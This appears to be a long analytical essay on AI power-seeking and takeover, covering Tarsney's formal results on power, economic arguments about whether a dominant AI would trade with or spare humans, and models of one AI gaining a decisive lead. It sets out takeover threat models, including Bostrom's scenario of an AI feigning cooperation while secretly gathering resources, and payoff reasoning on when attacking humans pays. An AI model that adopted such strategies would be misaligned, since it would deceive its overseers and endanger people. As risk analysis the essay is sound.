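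Other commenters thought Gallow's independence condition was unrealistic for this reason. Without it, a general bias towards resources is much more plausible, but nobody in the discussion proved that there is one.

### Tarsney's four kinds of power

Tarsney assumes less about random goals than Gallow does. His random agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities can come from any probability distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change how likely the combination is. It must not rule out any range of utilities. And it must give a probability of zero to agents that value every outcome equally, since they don't really have goals. The values of different outcomes don't have to be independent.

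The agent moves through a series of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. At each position it has a set of lotteries available, where a lottery assigns a probability to every possible outcome. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries and makes this precise in four ways.

| Kind of power | What the more powerful position offers | What a random agent chooses |
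|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery in the other position, and at least one more | More likely the powerful position |
| Interiority | Every lottery in the other position, with room to shift its odds slightly in any direction | Almost certainly the powerful position |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely the powerful position |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | More likely the powerful position |

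In the simplest case, one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others. An agent never loses by having the extra lotteries and sometimes gains. Tarsney's first proposition is that a random agent is therefore more likely than not to choose the position with more lotteries. It isn't certain to, because it may have no use for the extra ones.

His second proposition concerns interiority, where the agent always has a use for its extra power. Suppose there are three outcomes, each with a probability of 1/3 in the weaker position. In the stronger position, the agent can raise any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/4 each. It does better there whichever outcome it prefers. If it values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, its expected value is 1/2 instead of 1/3. It would accept a risk of nearly one in three of getting nothing to reach the stronger position.

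With the permuted versions, we can compare positions that lead to different outcomes. For example, a choice between a beach and a forest gives more power than a trip to a museum with no alternative, even though the museum is not one of the two options. Tarsney's third proposition is that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more power in this sense as the one with less.

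A random agent isn't always more likely to choose greater power. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down gives a choice between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down offers more lotteries, but both only move probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2. An agent is equally likely to prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2, and go up, or to prefer outcome 2, and go down. Permuted interiority rules out cases like this and, by Tarsney's fourth proposition, makes a random agent strictly more likely to choose greater power.

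These results support several items on Bostrom's list. A dead agent can't affect anything, and a living one could usually get much the same result by doing nothing, so survival gives it more power by inclusion. Free information also adds power by inclusion, because the agent can always ignore it. Money, energy and computing power might give an agent interiority by helping it achieve anything it wanted. Tarsney admits that the case for resources is weaker, because it assumes that they help with every possible goal.

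Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If you can get power without giving anything up, and it helps you get what you want, then it is useful, but the same is true of anything else that meets those conditions, even birthday candles. Tarsney accepts that his first two propositions are elementary but thinks they still matter because they imply that an agent may take risks or give something up to gain power.

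The greater limitation is that few real choices have this form, because almost every action closes off some possibilities while opening others. An AI that takes a year to build power stations, for instance, loses a year it could have used for something else. Neither position then includes the other, and often none of the four relations ranks them.

### Two positions that no measure of power can rank

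Tarsney's fifth proposition is that no complete ranking of positions by power can ensure that a random agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions. Power in this sense therefore can't be measured by giving each position a single number.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent has to choose between two positions. In the first, it can remove any one outcome, which leaves each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the other three with 1/6.

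An agent that dislikes one outcome values it at 0 and the other three at 1. If it removes the bad outcome, it is certain to get 1. If it boosts one of the good outcomes, the bad one still has a probability of 1/6, so the agent expects only 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome values it at 1 and the other three at 0. It expects 1/3 if it removes a bad outcome and 1/2 if it boosts the good one.

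| Agent | Removes one outcome | Boosts one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes only one outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agents choose differently, although each tries to get as much as it can by its own standards. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the few things it can't stand, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the few things it likes.

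Random agents will nearly all choose to remove an outcome if nearly all of them are easy to please, and to boost one if nearly all are hard to please. Both populations can satisfy Tarsney's three conditions, because the conditions don't restrict how many outcomes an agent tends to like. Any complete ranking places one position above the other or ranks them equally, so it will be wrong about at least one population.

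Tarsney considers one natural measure of power, which takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give to that set, and averages the results. In this example both positions score 31/48, or about 0.65, so they count as equally powerful. Yet a population of agents that are easy to please would overwhelmingly choose one of them. To predict what an AI will do in such a case, we need to know something about what it wants or how it got its goals.

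### Absolute power

The difficulty disappears if one position gives the agent absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents in the table could then get 1. Whatever an agent's goals are, no other position can be better for it, and most are worse. Near-absolute power is almost as good, because a small change in the lotteries an agent can choose from makes only a small change to what it can expect to get.

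How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on how good its prospects already are. Suppose a failed attempt would leave it with 0. The agent that likes only one outcome, and expects 1/2 by boosting it, would make the attempt if its chance of success was above 50 per cent. The agent that can remove the only outcome it dislikes already expects 1, so it has nothing to gain. Tarsney therefore makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good, and for cases in which seeking power would require too great a sacrifice.

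He thinks the idea of convergence tells us much less about AIs in a multipolar world. If no agent can hope for anything like total control, trying to gain power may carry large risks and close off options the agent values. A human politician, for instance, gives up the chance of a quiet private life. Different goals will then favour different compromises, and we can't predict which one an AI will choose without knowing its goals.

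The argument depends heavily on Bostrom's singleton, because the mathematics most strongly supports predictions about an AI with unknown goals when that AI has a good chance of becoming a singleton. We learn more from the mathematics about why an AI would want to become a singleton than about what it would do afterwards.

An aversion to seeking power could change the prediction. Tarsney allows that an agent might dislike some actions regardless of their consequences, and if the dislike could be strong enough, no kind of power would attract every agent. But if we really know nothing about an AI's values, he suggests, an aversion to power is no more likely than a love of it, so agents might still tend to seek power. He doesn't claim that we know so little about the AIs people will actually build, but he thinks even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would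 be more than enough to worry about.

An agent can also seek power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines some friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza without having taken any from the others.

This works only because they defer to one another. When agents want different things and won't defer, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it. If an AI wants to cover a field with solar panels and a farmer wants to grow wheat there, they can't both have the final say over the field. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly competitive in such cases, but leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power would also have reason to disempower others.

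## Economic reasoning: whether trade or low cost would protect humans

An AI that wanted a farmer's field for its solar panels might do better by paying the farmer to look after them or putting them somewhere else. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe several critics who expected powerful AIs to reason this way. J. Storrs Hall argued in 2007 that such AIs would behave ethically because they would gain from trade. In 2008, Mark Waser argued that cooperation and trade help with almost any goal, just as resources do, so intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics.

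Hall and Waser assume that humans have something to sell. Tipler's argument from plentiful resources assumes only that leaving humans alone costs very little.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of staying alive

Hall relied on the law of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in the nineteenth century. It explains why a country that is better than another at producing everything can still gain by trading with it. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, illustrates the law with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

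| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both buns and hot dogs faster than Sylvania, but its lead is bigger in buns. In the time each takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. If they trade at two buns per hot dog, each spends less time getting what it buys than it would spend making it. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, so each ends up with 30 buns and 30 hot dogs.

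The example assumes that the Sylvanians have enough to live on and that Freedonia can't just take their country. Suppose a person needs 10 units of energy a day to stay alive, and an AI could do that person's daily work with 1 unit. The AI will never pay more than 1 unit for the work. Someone who owns a field that supplies the 10 units can still gain from trade. If the AI pays 0.8 units a day, the worker gains 0.8 and the AI saves 0.2. Someone who owns nothing earns only 0.8 of the 10 units needed and starves. If the AI can take the field at no cost, it gains 10 units a day and gives up a saving of only 0.2.

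Yudkowsky's example of this is the horse. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but it was not always worth feeding them.

Some economists are more hopeful about human wages. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites Noah Smith's argument that AIs could become so productive at a few valuable tasks that doing anything else would waste their time, which would leave well-paid work for people. It also cites a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who report a consensus among economists that labour and capital (including machines) are complements. If machines were mainly substitutes for workers, labour's share of income should have fallen a great deal over time, and it hasn't.

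But past machines needed people to run them. Once an AI can do a job without people, nobody has a reason to pay a person much more than it costs to have the AI do it. Comparative advantage guarantees that there is still something worth paying people to do, so everyone who wants a job can find one. But if the AI costs less than keeping a person alive, wages can fall below subsistence.

### Why we don't trade with ants

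People who doubt that AIs would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) replies that ants have plenty to offer. They could clean pipes, chase away other insects or look for cracks in a foundation. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, and she guesses that $5 of sugar would hire them. A colony that strips a small carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria.

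We can't steal the work ants could do for us, because killing them would get us only their dirt and a few crumbs. Grace thinks we don't trade with them for it because we can't tell them what we want or get them to keep a promise. An AI could talk to us, so it wouldn't have this problem. Even people with no useful skills could agree to move out of its way.

Grace is right that weak workers can still be useful, but ants would be good value because they eat so little, whereas the person in the energy example costs ten times what the work is worth. She accepts that humans may at some point have no skill that AIs lack, though she thinks AIs could become very powerful well before then. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that at that later stage, a capable enough AI would take people apart and use their atoms to build a better trading partner. If we could build robot ants that cleaned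 the floor for $1 a day, we would stop paying the real ones $5. An AI would pay people to move only if removing them cost more, which is unlikely if it is already a singleton.

### What the AI is short of

Salib and Goldstein think people might keep a comparative advantage long after AIs surpass them at everything. They imagine a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

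An AI can copy itself, so it is unlikely to be short of time as Alice is. Salib and Goldstein expect it to be short of computer chips or energy, and which one is scarce matters a great deal to humans. If an AI wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible and had plenty of energy but few chips, it might hire people to maintain its servers and keep those chips running. People don't need advanced chips to live, so the AI could pay them in energy and vaccines. If energy were scarce, however, every worker would use up what the AI needed most. Salib and Goldstein conclude that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

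The case with scarce chips is plausible for an AI that has just become powerful, since chip factories take years to build. It is less plausible for a secure singleton, which could build more factories using the land and energy that support people. Chips would then stay scarce only if something other than land and energy limited production.

### The cost of a little sunlight

Tipler's argument doesn't need people to be useful. An advanced AI might surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures nearly all its light. To spare the Earth, it could leave a gap. The Earth blocks sunlight like a flat disc of radius R, and the Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius d is the distance between them. The Earth's share is therefore

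πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion.

Yudkowsky points out that the same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which he puts at $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. He also won't buy a biscuit from you for $77, because he can get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people could trade for their sunlight only if they used it to produce something worth more to the AI than what the AI could make with that light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could.

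This is a good answer to Tipler if the AI has a use for all that energy, but the comparison doesn't show that it does. Yudkowsky argues that if a company built an AI that ran off to the woods with one small solar panel, the company would count this as a failure and build a more ambitious one. That argument applies only until an AI becomes dominant. Nobody can replace a singleton without its consent, so an unambitious AI that became one could stay in power.

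The AI might also want the Sun itself. The essay *On Eating the Sun* observes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that the theoretical limit on a computer's speed rises with its mass. An AI that dismantled the Sun couldn't spare the Earth just by leaving a gap for sunlight, but it could light the planet artificially. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, equivalent to about 2 kilograms of mass per second, while the Sun has a mass of about 2 × 10^30 kilograms. Even with very inefficient lamps, the lighting would use only a tiny fraction of that mass.

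### Heat and haste

The sunlight figure is what an AI would give up if it already had the whole Sun at its disposal. A new AI would start on Earth, where the land, power stations and factories that people use are a large share of what it could reach. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to prefer fast plans, because a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century. It would want its own factories and laboratories early on, and might find it quickest to build them where people live.

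Heat could be a bigger problem than land. Suppose the AI's machines ran on nuclear power and gave off as much heat as a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the average surface temperature, now about 288 kelvins (15 °C), would rise to roughly

288 × 1.1^(1/4) ≈ 295 kelvins

This is about 7 degrees warmer than today. That much warming would take about 600 times as much energy as humanity uses now, but an industry that started at today's level and doubled every year would reach that in a little over nine years. Two years later, the planet would be about 25 degrees warmer than today. This calculation leaves out clouds, ice and much else, but it shows how people could die without the AI taking any of their farms.

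To avoid this, the AI would have to limit its industry on Earth and build more in space. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, thinks keeping people alive would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He expects the delay to reduce the resources it could eventually use by well under a billionth. If those resources last for ten billion years, a month is less than one part in 100 billion of that time.

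This estimate depends on the AI being patient. If it discounted the future at 5 per cent a year, a month's delay would lose it about 0.4 per cent of everything it hoped to gain, millions of times more than a billionth. Greenblatt also mentions a case that wouldn't apply to a singleton, in which AIs are racing one another and can't agree to slow down. An AI that stopped to protect people might then lose most of its share.

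An AI still fighting for control would have a stronger reason to kill people, since they could get in its way or build a rival. Suppose killing most people would raise its chance of taking over from 90 to 91 per cent. That extra chance is worth 1 per cent of everything it stands to gain, which is ten million times as much as a billionth of it. A reason to spare people that is strong enough to make the AI wait a month before building more factories could be far too weak to stop it from killing them in this case.

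### Whether a slight concern would be enough

An AI that gave human survival even a tiny weight might use some of its resources to keep people alive. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* describes an exchange in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that AIs would quite plausibly be at least somewhat nice to people, as people are to animals. A billionth of the world's annual output is a little over $100,000, and people spend far more than that to protect animals they will never see.

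Soares replies in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. The concern would have to survive as the AI became more capable and reflected on what it wanted. It would also have to be for people themselves, because an AI that merely liked having something like humans around might prefer puppets built out of people's atoms.

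A comment in the same discussion argues that human values include Stalin's as well as the Buddha's, so an AI that inherits a sliver of them might not be kind to anyone in particular. The commenter asks how many of your own children would have to be starving before you killed a dog for meat. The comparison gives good reason to worry about an AI that is fighting for control, but a secure singleton that had to give up only a billionth of its resources would not face that kind of scarcity.

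Greenblatt estimates the odds in what he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. Assuming that misaligned AIs have already taken over, he thinks there is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that such a small motive would not be enough. This gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and is enough. After adding the dangers of the takeover itself and a smaller chance that AIs would want to kill people, he arrives at about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. On average, he expects about half of all people to die.

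A reader who replied to Greenblatt put the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The reader imagines an AI that counts each person it kills as a loss of 1, and values a star at 1,000 if it uses the star itself but only 10 if humans do. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad as losing eight million stars, so the AI would make large sacrifices to avoid it but would never give humans a star. The reader thinks such a concern is very unlikely, because getting an AI to value people properly would take so much successful alignment work that the AI probably wouldn't take over.

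Both sides expect that AIs would kill everyone if they had all the power and no motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks the deaths would probably be a by-product of industrial growth. The two sides disagree about whether AIs would be that indifferent, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate this. The disagreement matters more because sparing humanity would take few of an AI's resources, so a concern too weak to affect anything else the AI did could decide whether people live.

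### Rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein want to give AIs a reason for peace that doesn't depend on their caring about people. The law now treats an AI as property, so its owner can switch it off or retrain it if its goals turn out to be wrong. An AI that expects this has a reason to attack first, and so do people who expect it to attack. The following table is based on their illustration and lists the human side's payoff first.

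| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans hold back | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but if both attack, each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to enforce it. But the two sides could make many small deals, such as computing power in return for a cancer drug. If every deal is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 deals each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

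Salib and Goldstein say that if the players discounted later gains, they would generally just need more deals. That is true only if the discount is small. If each deal is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, trade would still be the better choice at a discount of up to about 20 per cent a year, but with one deal a year, an ordinary interest rate would make attacking better.

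A singleton creates a more serious problem. In the model, an attack brings a single payoff and ends the game, but a field that the AI has seized goes on producing energy. In the energy example, the AI gains 0.2 units a day by trading and 10 by taking the field, so the advantage of taking it grows by 9.8 units each day. If the AI discounts each day by 1 per cent, it would have to lose at least 9.8/0.01 = 980 units in the attack for trade to be the better choice. A singleton could take the field and lose very little, and no court could make it give the field back.

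Salib and Goldstein designed their proposal for AIs of moderate power, which might win a war with humanity but couldn't be sure of it. They accept that much stronger AIs may need nothing from us. They would also deny AIs the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep everything private, partly because these rights could upset the balance of power. Their proposal could therefore help prevent a war before any AI became a singleton, but it offers little protection afterwards. Even before then, peace would depend on trust, because if one side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack.

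They cite evidence that trade encourages peace between people. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries have less religious conflict today. But neither group could do without the other. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the European conquest of the Americas, where the land was often worth more to the Europeans than trade with the people who lived on it.

### Other powers in the universe

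A singleton on Earth might still have to consider stronger agents elsewhere. In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more agents whose preferences prevail on the largest scale. They could be alien civilisations, superintelligences, the creators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He doesn't think we are especially likely to find aliens in the observable universe, but the whole universe may be vastly larger or even infinite.

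These agents might share norms, much as countries do. Even if they can't reach an AI, they could influence it by predicting what it will do and rewarding or punishing it in places they control, if it cares what happens there. Some might also meet it later. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be much better than we are at working out what the norms are and whether it has a reason to follow them. Even an AI with no moral feelings might follow them if doing so serves its own interests.

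This might protect people if the norms required powerful newcomers to treat weaker beings well, but Bostrom doesn't claim that they do. He lists several ways the host might weigh competing interests, including one vote per civilisation and one vote per unit of free energy. Humans would do very badly under the second. He is mainly asking what kind of AI people should build, and he warns against insisting that our own norms must always prevail.

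He also suggests that the host might prefer newcomers whose goals are easy to satisfy. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, so they have good reason to compromise. An AI that always wants more has less reason to accept a modest share, although it might still accept one if it expected to lose a fight.

Someone elsewhere might also pay the AI to keep humans alive. Greenblatt lists this as one possible source of a small motive, since even a tiny payment could cover the cost. The reader who disagreed with him doubts that many aliens would want it enough, because they would have to be sad about losing humans in particular, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for. The AI might also scan human brains, kill the people to make room for its factories, and sell the stored scans.

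The 2026 critique *What can we say about the cosmic host?* objects that Bostrom's idea needs better support for its assumptions about what advanced AIs and aliens would want and whether they would come to think alike. It is hard to see how anyone could test these assumptions now. Bostrom's argument gives a cautious AI a possible reason to hold back, but we don't know whether the host exists, what it wants or whether it cares about us.

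### Outcomes short of extinction

People could survive under a dominant AI and still lose nearly everything else. Greenblatt thinks keeping them alive by preserving the Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. He thinks that letting the environment collapse and keeping people in a shelter would take less, and that running them as digital copies might take about a trillionth. If an AI copies someone in this way against their wishes, he counts it as death.

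| Outcome | What people keep | What could lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nothing | Indifference, or a struggle for control that kills everyone |
| Confinement | Their lives and a very small share of resources | A slight concern for survival, or payment from outside |
| Comfortable disempowerment | Good lives, perhaps on an intact Earth, but no control over the future | A concern for how well people live, or a lasting need for their work |

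An AI that cared only slightly about people would be more likely to build them a shelter than to preserve the Earth, because a shelter would use fewer resources. If it cared only whether people were alive, it would have no reason to make the shelter pleasant.

*John Clark Levin's Shortform* predicts a more extreme result than Greenblatt does, with either relatively few deaths or extinction. Levin thinks people would fight back if industry began to destroy the places where they live, so they wouldn't die off as a side effect. But a singleton could defeat any resistance, and whether it did so without killing everyone would depend on how much it cared about them.

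In Salib and Goldstein's most hopeful case, people become immensely wealthy by working for AIs. People under a singleton could be richer than anyone is today, but they couldn't enforce the arrangement. If the AI stopped needing their work, or found a better use for the Earth, it could take back everything it had let them keep.

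## Whether one AI could come to dominate: history, growth models and current measurements

Trade and agreements give people little protection from an AI that nobody can challenge, so it matters a lot whether any AI could reach that position. In chapters 5 and 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers how one AI project might get far enough ahead of the others to decide the future on its own.

### How a short lead could become decisive

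A decisive strategic advantage depends on what others have, so a company with a very capable AI doesn't have one if a rival's AI is equally good.

*Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace's (2014) reading guide to chapter 5 of Bostrom's book, adds that an AI could be more capable than all of humanity without having a decisive strategic advantage. If thousands of companies each controlled some of its copies, the copies would work for thousands of different purposes. She says this is the usual outcome with new technology.

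Bostrom compares the gap between the leading project and its rivals with the length of the takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the runner-up is three months behind and the takeoff takes a week, the leader has a superintelligence for three months before anyone else does. If the takeoff takes ten years, the two projects are at nearly the same stage throughout. With a takeoff of several months, either outcome is possible. A rival that starts its own takeoff before the leader finishes might still lose, because if progress keeps speeding up, the rival could be fairly weak when the leader reaches superintelligence.

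The gap also depends on whether researchers publish their ideas, which shrinks it, and whether a government seizes the leading project. Bostrom thinks a small team could succeed if all but a few of the necessary ideas were already public. Governments could easily watch a very large project but might never notice a small one kept secret from the start.

*The polarity problem draft* defines the "polarity problem" as the question of how likely a single AI is to dominate once at least one strategic, power-seeking AI exists. A natural first answer is that such an AI would try to stop others from becoming powerful, and would succeed if it gained power quickly relative to how far behind its rivals were.

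### Why an AI might use an advantage that a state would not

States have sometimes had large military leads without trying to conquer the world. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be less likely to hold back, partly because it may lack the caution people show when they already have a lot to lose.

A government that values its present position at 90, world domination at 100 and destruction at 0 would risk destruction for domination only if its chance of success was above 90 per cent. An AI that values each unit of resources equally and controls a thousandth of what it could have would gamble at any chance above 0.1 per cent, if failure would leave it with nothing. But an AI that wanted only 32 paperclips, already had them and was almost certain of the count would be more like the government, because it would have very little to gain from a risky attack.

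Human groups also worry about loyalty, because a general who helps a president take over the world might then remove the president. An AI might avoid this problem by giving the work to copies that share its goals. Many people also have moral objections to conquest, which an indifferent AI would lack.

In chapter 6, Bostrom outlines a takeover in four stages. Researchers first build an AI that still depends on them for most of its improvement. It then becomes better at AI research than they are and improves itself rapidly, which lets it acquire other skills, such as hacking and persuasion. Next it prepares in secret, perhaps by pretending to cooperate while it gains money and computers. Finally it acts openly, once people can no longer stop it. It might attack them directly, or its factories might kill them by ruining the places where they live.

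A reader of the guide doubts that an AI could learn everything it needed before anyone noticed. He imagines a hedge fund whose AI is superhuman at hacking, trading and reading business documents. Competitors would soon notice the profits and investigators would find the crimes, before the AI had learned to influence politicians or run an army of robots. Bostrom's scenario avoids this problem only if the AI becomes good at AI research early and can use that ability to acquire the skills it lacks. If some of those skills require years of practice with real people, its creators would have much longer to catch it.

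### Bombs, satellites and conquistadors

Rivals have usually copied strategic technologies fairly quickly, with gaps of a few months to a few years in Bostrom's historical examples. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed about four months later.

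These gaps suggest that an AI project probably wouldn't lead by decades. They are much weaker evidence about what it could do with a one-year lead, because an AI, unlike an atomic bomb, might help design a better successor.

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and didn't produce a singleton. One reader of KatjaGrace's guide thinks it could have, if the United States had attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs and kept building more. Another replies that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a great deal of territory, much of its army and most of its industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. He thinks it might have responded to a nuclear attack by overrunning the rest of Europe. We can't test either claim, and the United States may not have had a decisive strategic advantage, so the monopoly is poor evidence about what happens when someone has one.

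The United States also offered to share control through the Baruch Plan, which would have put all nuclear technology, including weapons, under an international body. The Soviet Union refused because communist countries could be outvoted in the United Nations. If two powers couldn't agree on control of a weapon they both feared, they might find it just as hard to agree on control of AI.

The Spanish conquests of the sixteenth century are the best-known examples on the other side. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each arrived in the Americas with a few hundred men and defeated an empire of millions. One reader objects that disease killed many of their opponents, and another that many local people joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo answers that an AI could have human allies too, and thinks an AI takeover might look like a world war between human groups, with the AI advising one of them.

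The conquests by Cortés and Pizarro show that an invader can defeat a society stronger than itself by using the divisions within that society. They make an AI takeover easier to imagine, but we can't estimate its probability from them, because people remember these two conquests for succeeding and we don't learn from them how often small forces fail. The conquerors also had a country behind them and immunity to the diseases they brought, and unlike an AI, they didn't need electricity.

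### One project or the whole economy

The idea of a runaway lead goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would cause an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky developed this into the view that one project could pull away from everyone else, because an AI gets better at making improvements as it improves, and can use each one immediately without selling it or explaining it to anyone. Human evolution gives the view some support. Bostrom notes that fairly small changes in brain size and organisation separated our ancestors from other apes and enormously increased what they could do.

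KatjaGrace asks why money doesn't work the same way, since people can invest money to get more of it. One reader suggests that improving the design of your own mind is a new kind of investment, and that modern economic growth would have looked explosive to people who lived before it. Another compares a superintelligence to a large island that trades mostly with itself, so outsiders don't see how fast it is growing.

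The economist Robin Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher, thinks no single discovery is likely to matter that much. He never saw one reasonable overall design for an AI do far better than another. Most big systems improved because people got many details right. If that remains true, a project working alone would have to match the improvements that thousands of other teams were making and sharing.

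Hanson thinks growth could speed up again. He estimates that the economy doubled about every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies, and every 6.3 years under pure industrial growth. One more jump of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks. Bostrom, who reports these figures, puts little weight on the pattern and thinks there are stronger reasons to take superintelligence seriously. Even if the pattern continued, the whole economy might speed up together, as Hanson expects, with no single project in charge.

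In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's guide, Paul Christiano argues that a small group with better technology usually sells it or loses its lead to larger groups. He calculates that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thinks such a jump is conceivable but unlikely.

A reader replies that an AI doesn't have to produce more than everyone else, because it could steal or defeat a few armies. Christiano thinks AI is better suited to production than to war, which needs large investments in people and equipment. He also thinks a government would be more likely to seize a rich AI company than the company would be to seize the world. He is more worried about a sudden change in what counts as valuable. If AI research went from a tiny part of the economy to nearly all of it, a company with 0.01 per cent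 of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent.

Growth can be continuous without being evenly shared. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues against a view in which many projects grow together, trade with and steal from one another, and form coalitions against whoever is ahead. Such coalitions are possible but not automatic. The second- to tenth-strongest countries could unite against the strongest, but they usually don't.

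### What a six-month lead is worth

Some of this disagreement comes from measuring leads in different ways. Suppose two projects double in ability every T months, and the second stays exactly six months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(6/T)

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 2 weeks | About 8,000 times |

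Every row assumes a six-month lead. With the two-week doubling time from Hanson's pattern, that lead gives a project an advantage almost as large as the 10,000-fold increase that Christiano considers unlikely. So a project could gain an enormous advantage without a sudden jump if everyone's growth became fast enough and its rivals didn't catch up.

The lead can also shrink or grow. If the leader starts at 1.4 times its rival's level and doubles every 12 months, a rival that copies its work and doubles every 9 months catches up after 18 months. If the doubling times are reversed, the leader's advantage grows to 2 times over the same period.

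Growth might also speed up continuously. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay from a research organisation that studies advanced AI, uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k sets the pace. The larger the output, the faster it grows. The formula gives infinite output at time 1/(kY₀), so it must stop applying before then. Suppose the leader would reach that point after 12 months and its rival after 18. The leader's output is then (18 − t)/(12 − t) times the rival's. It starts 1.5 times as large, is twice as large after 6 months, and is 7 times as large after 11. The rival is following the same path six months later, but each of those months is worth more than the last.

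### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

These calculations assume that growth speeds up. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AIs could make this happen with a fixed amount of computer hardware by repeatedly improving the software that runs on it. Sceptics expect progress to stall until people can design and build better chips. The answer matters for how concentrated power becomes as well as how fast growth is. One company can improve its own software, but chip production relies on specialised suppliers in many countries, and any of them might demand a share of the benefits or refuse to help.

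Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research organisation Epoch AI. In their main calculation, the acceleration sustains itself if

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, e is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index, and c measures how many points the index rises as software becomes more efficient. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is 1, and that c is about 6.5. The condition then holds if e is above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

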